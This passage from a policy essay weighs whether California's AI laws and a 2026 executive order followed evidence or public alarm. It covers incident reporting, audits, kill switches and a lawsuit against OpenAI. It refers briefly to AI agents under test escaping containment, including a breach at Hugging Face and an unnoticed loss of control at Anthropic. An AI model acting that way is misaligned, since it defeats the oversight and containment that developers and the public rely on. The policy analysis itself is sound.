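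A less flattering explanation is that Newsom waited until people were frightened. Kuang attributes the order to growing public alarm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Newsom is also widely expected to run for president. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported on the day of the order that neither candidate to succeed him would commit to firm policies on AI safety. Two months later, when there was more evidence and he had won the election, Xavier Becerra promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law.

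Evidence and alarm are hard to separate when the same event produces both. One way to try is to look at each measure in turn and ask what changed.

The evidence on incident reporting did change, because the Hugging Face breach showed that SB 53's definition of an incident could miss a serious loss of control. Critics might have predicted this from the late amendments, but a real case is far more persuasive.

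Much less changed on outside audits. The California Report supported independent assessment in June 2025, while describing the evidence of catastrophic risk as inconclusive. SB 53 then left audits out, and 458 days passed between the report and the order that raised the question of whether to require them. Newsom can't plausibly attribute that delay to missing evidence, since his own experts hadn't thought it necessary to wait. The legislature, which wrote the bill he signed, and the companies that lobbied over it are also partly responsible.

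The incidents only partly support the case for a kill switch. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the problem for about three months. A switch helps only if someone knows it is needed, so better monitoring would have helped more.

Policy therefore seems to have followed evidence on SB 53 and the wider reporting duty, but the charge of avoidable delay is fair for audits. As far as anyone knows, the delay has done little harm. The reported incidents involved no deaths and nothing close to $500 million of damage. That was partly luck, because Newsom could not have known in 2025 that the first serious failures would be small. One sequence of events does not show that dangerous AI always gives a mild warning first.

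### What if SB 1047 had been law?

Nobody can know whether the vetoed bill would have prevented the incidents of 2026, but some of its provisions clearly wouldn't have. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases exempted training and testing, and the agents in these incidents were being tested. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to report its incidents in April, when it was unaware of them.

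The bill's other duties, especially the independent audits, might have helped. A good auditor might have asked whether the test environments were actually sealed, though a mediocre one might have checked only that the company had a document saying they were. Even a good audit might have come too late, because the audits were yearly and the next one could have fallen after July.

Other effects are even harder to guess. Companies might have challenged the law in court, or spent more on containment because they feared fines. Legislators might have considered the problem solved, as Newsom feared, and never passed SB 53. Heavier penalties might also have made OpenAI slower to disclose the breach, and its disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

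Researchers usually study a law's effect by comparing places that have it with places that don't. That would not have worked well for SB 1047 even if it had become law. A handful of companies build nearly all the frontier models, most of them do business in California, and they sell the same models everywhere, so researchers would have had no separate, unaffected AI industry to use for comparison.

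A lawsuit may supply part of the answer. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under existing state law, calling the company's practices a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. If that is true, it is a better argument for a rule covering all of them than for no rule. No court has yet tested the allegations. If the case goes forward, OpenAI may have to hand over records of what its staff knew about the weaknesses of the test environment, and those records would be a fair guide to what a competent auditor could have found there.
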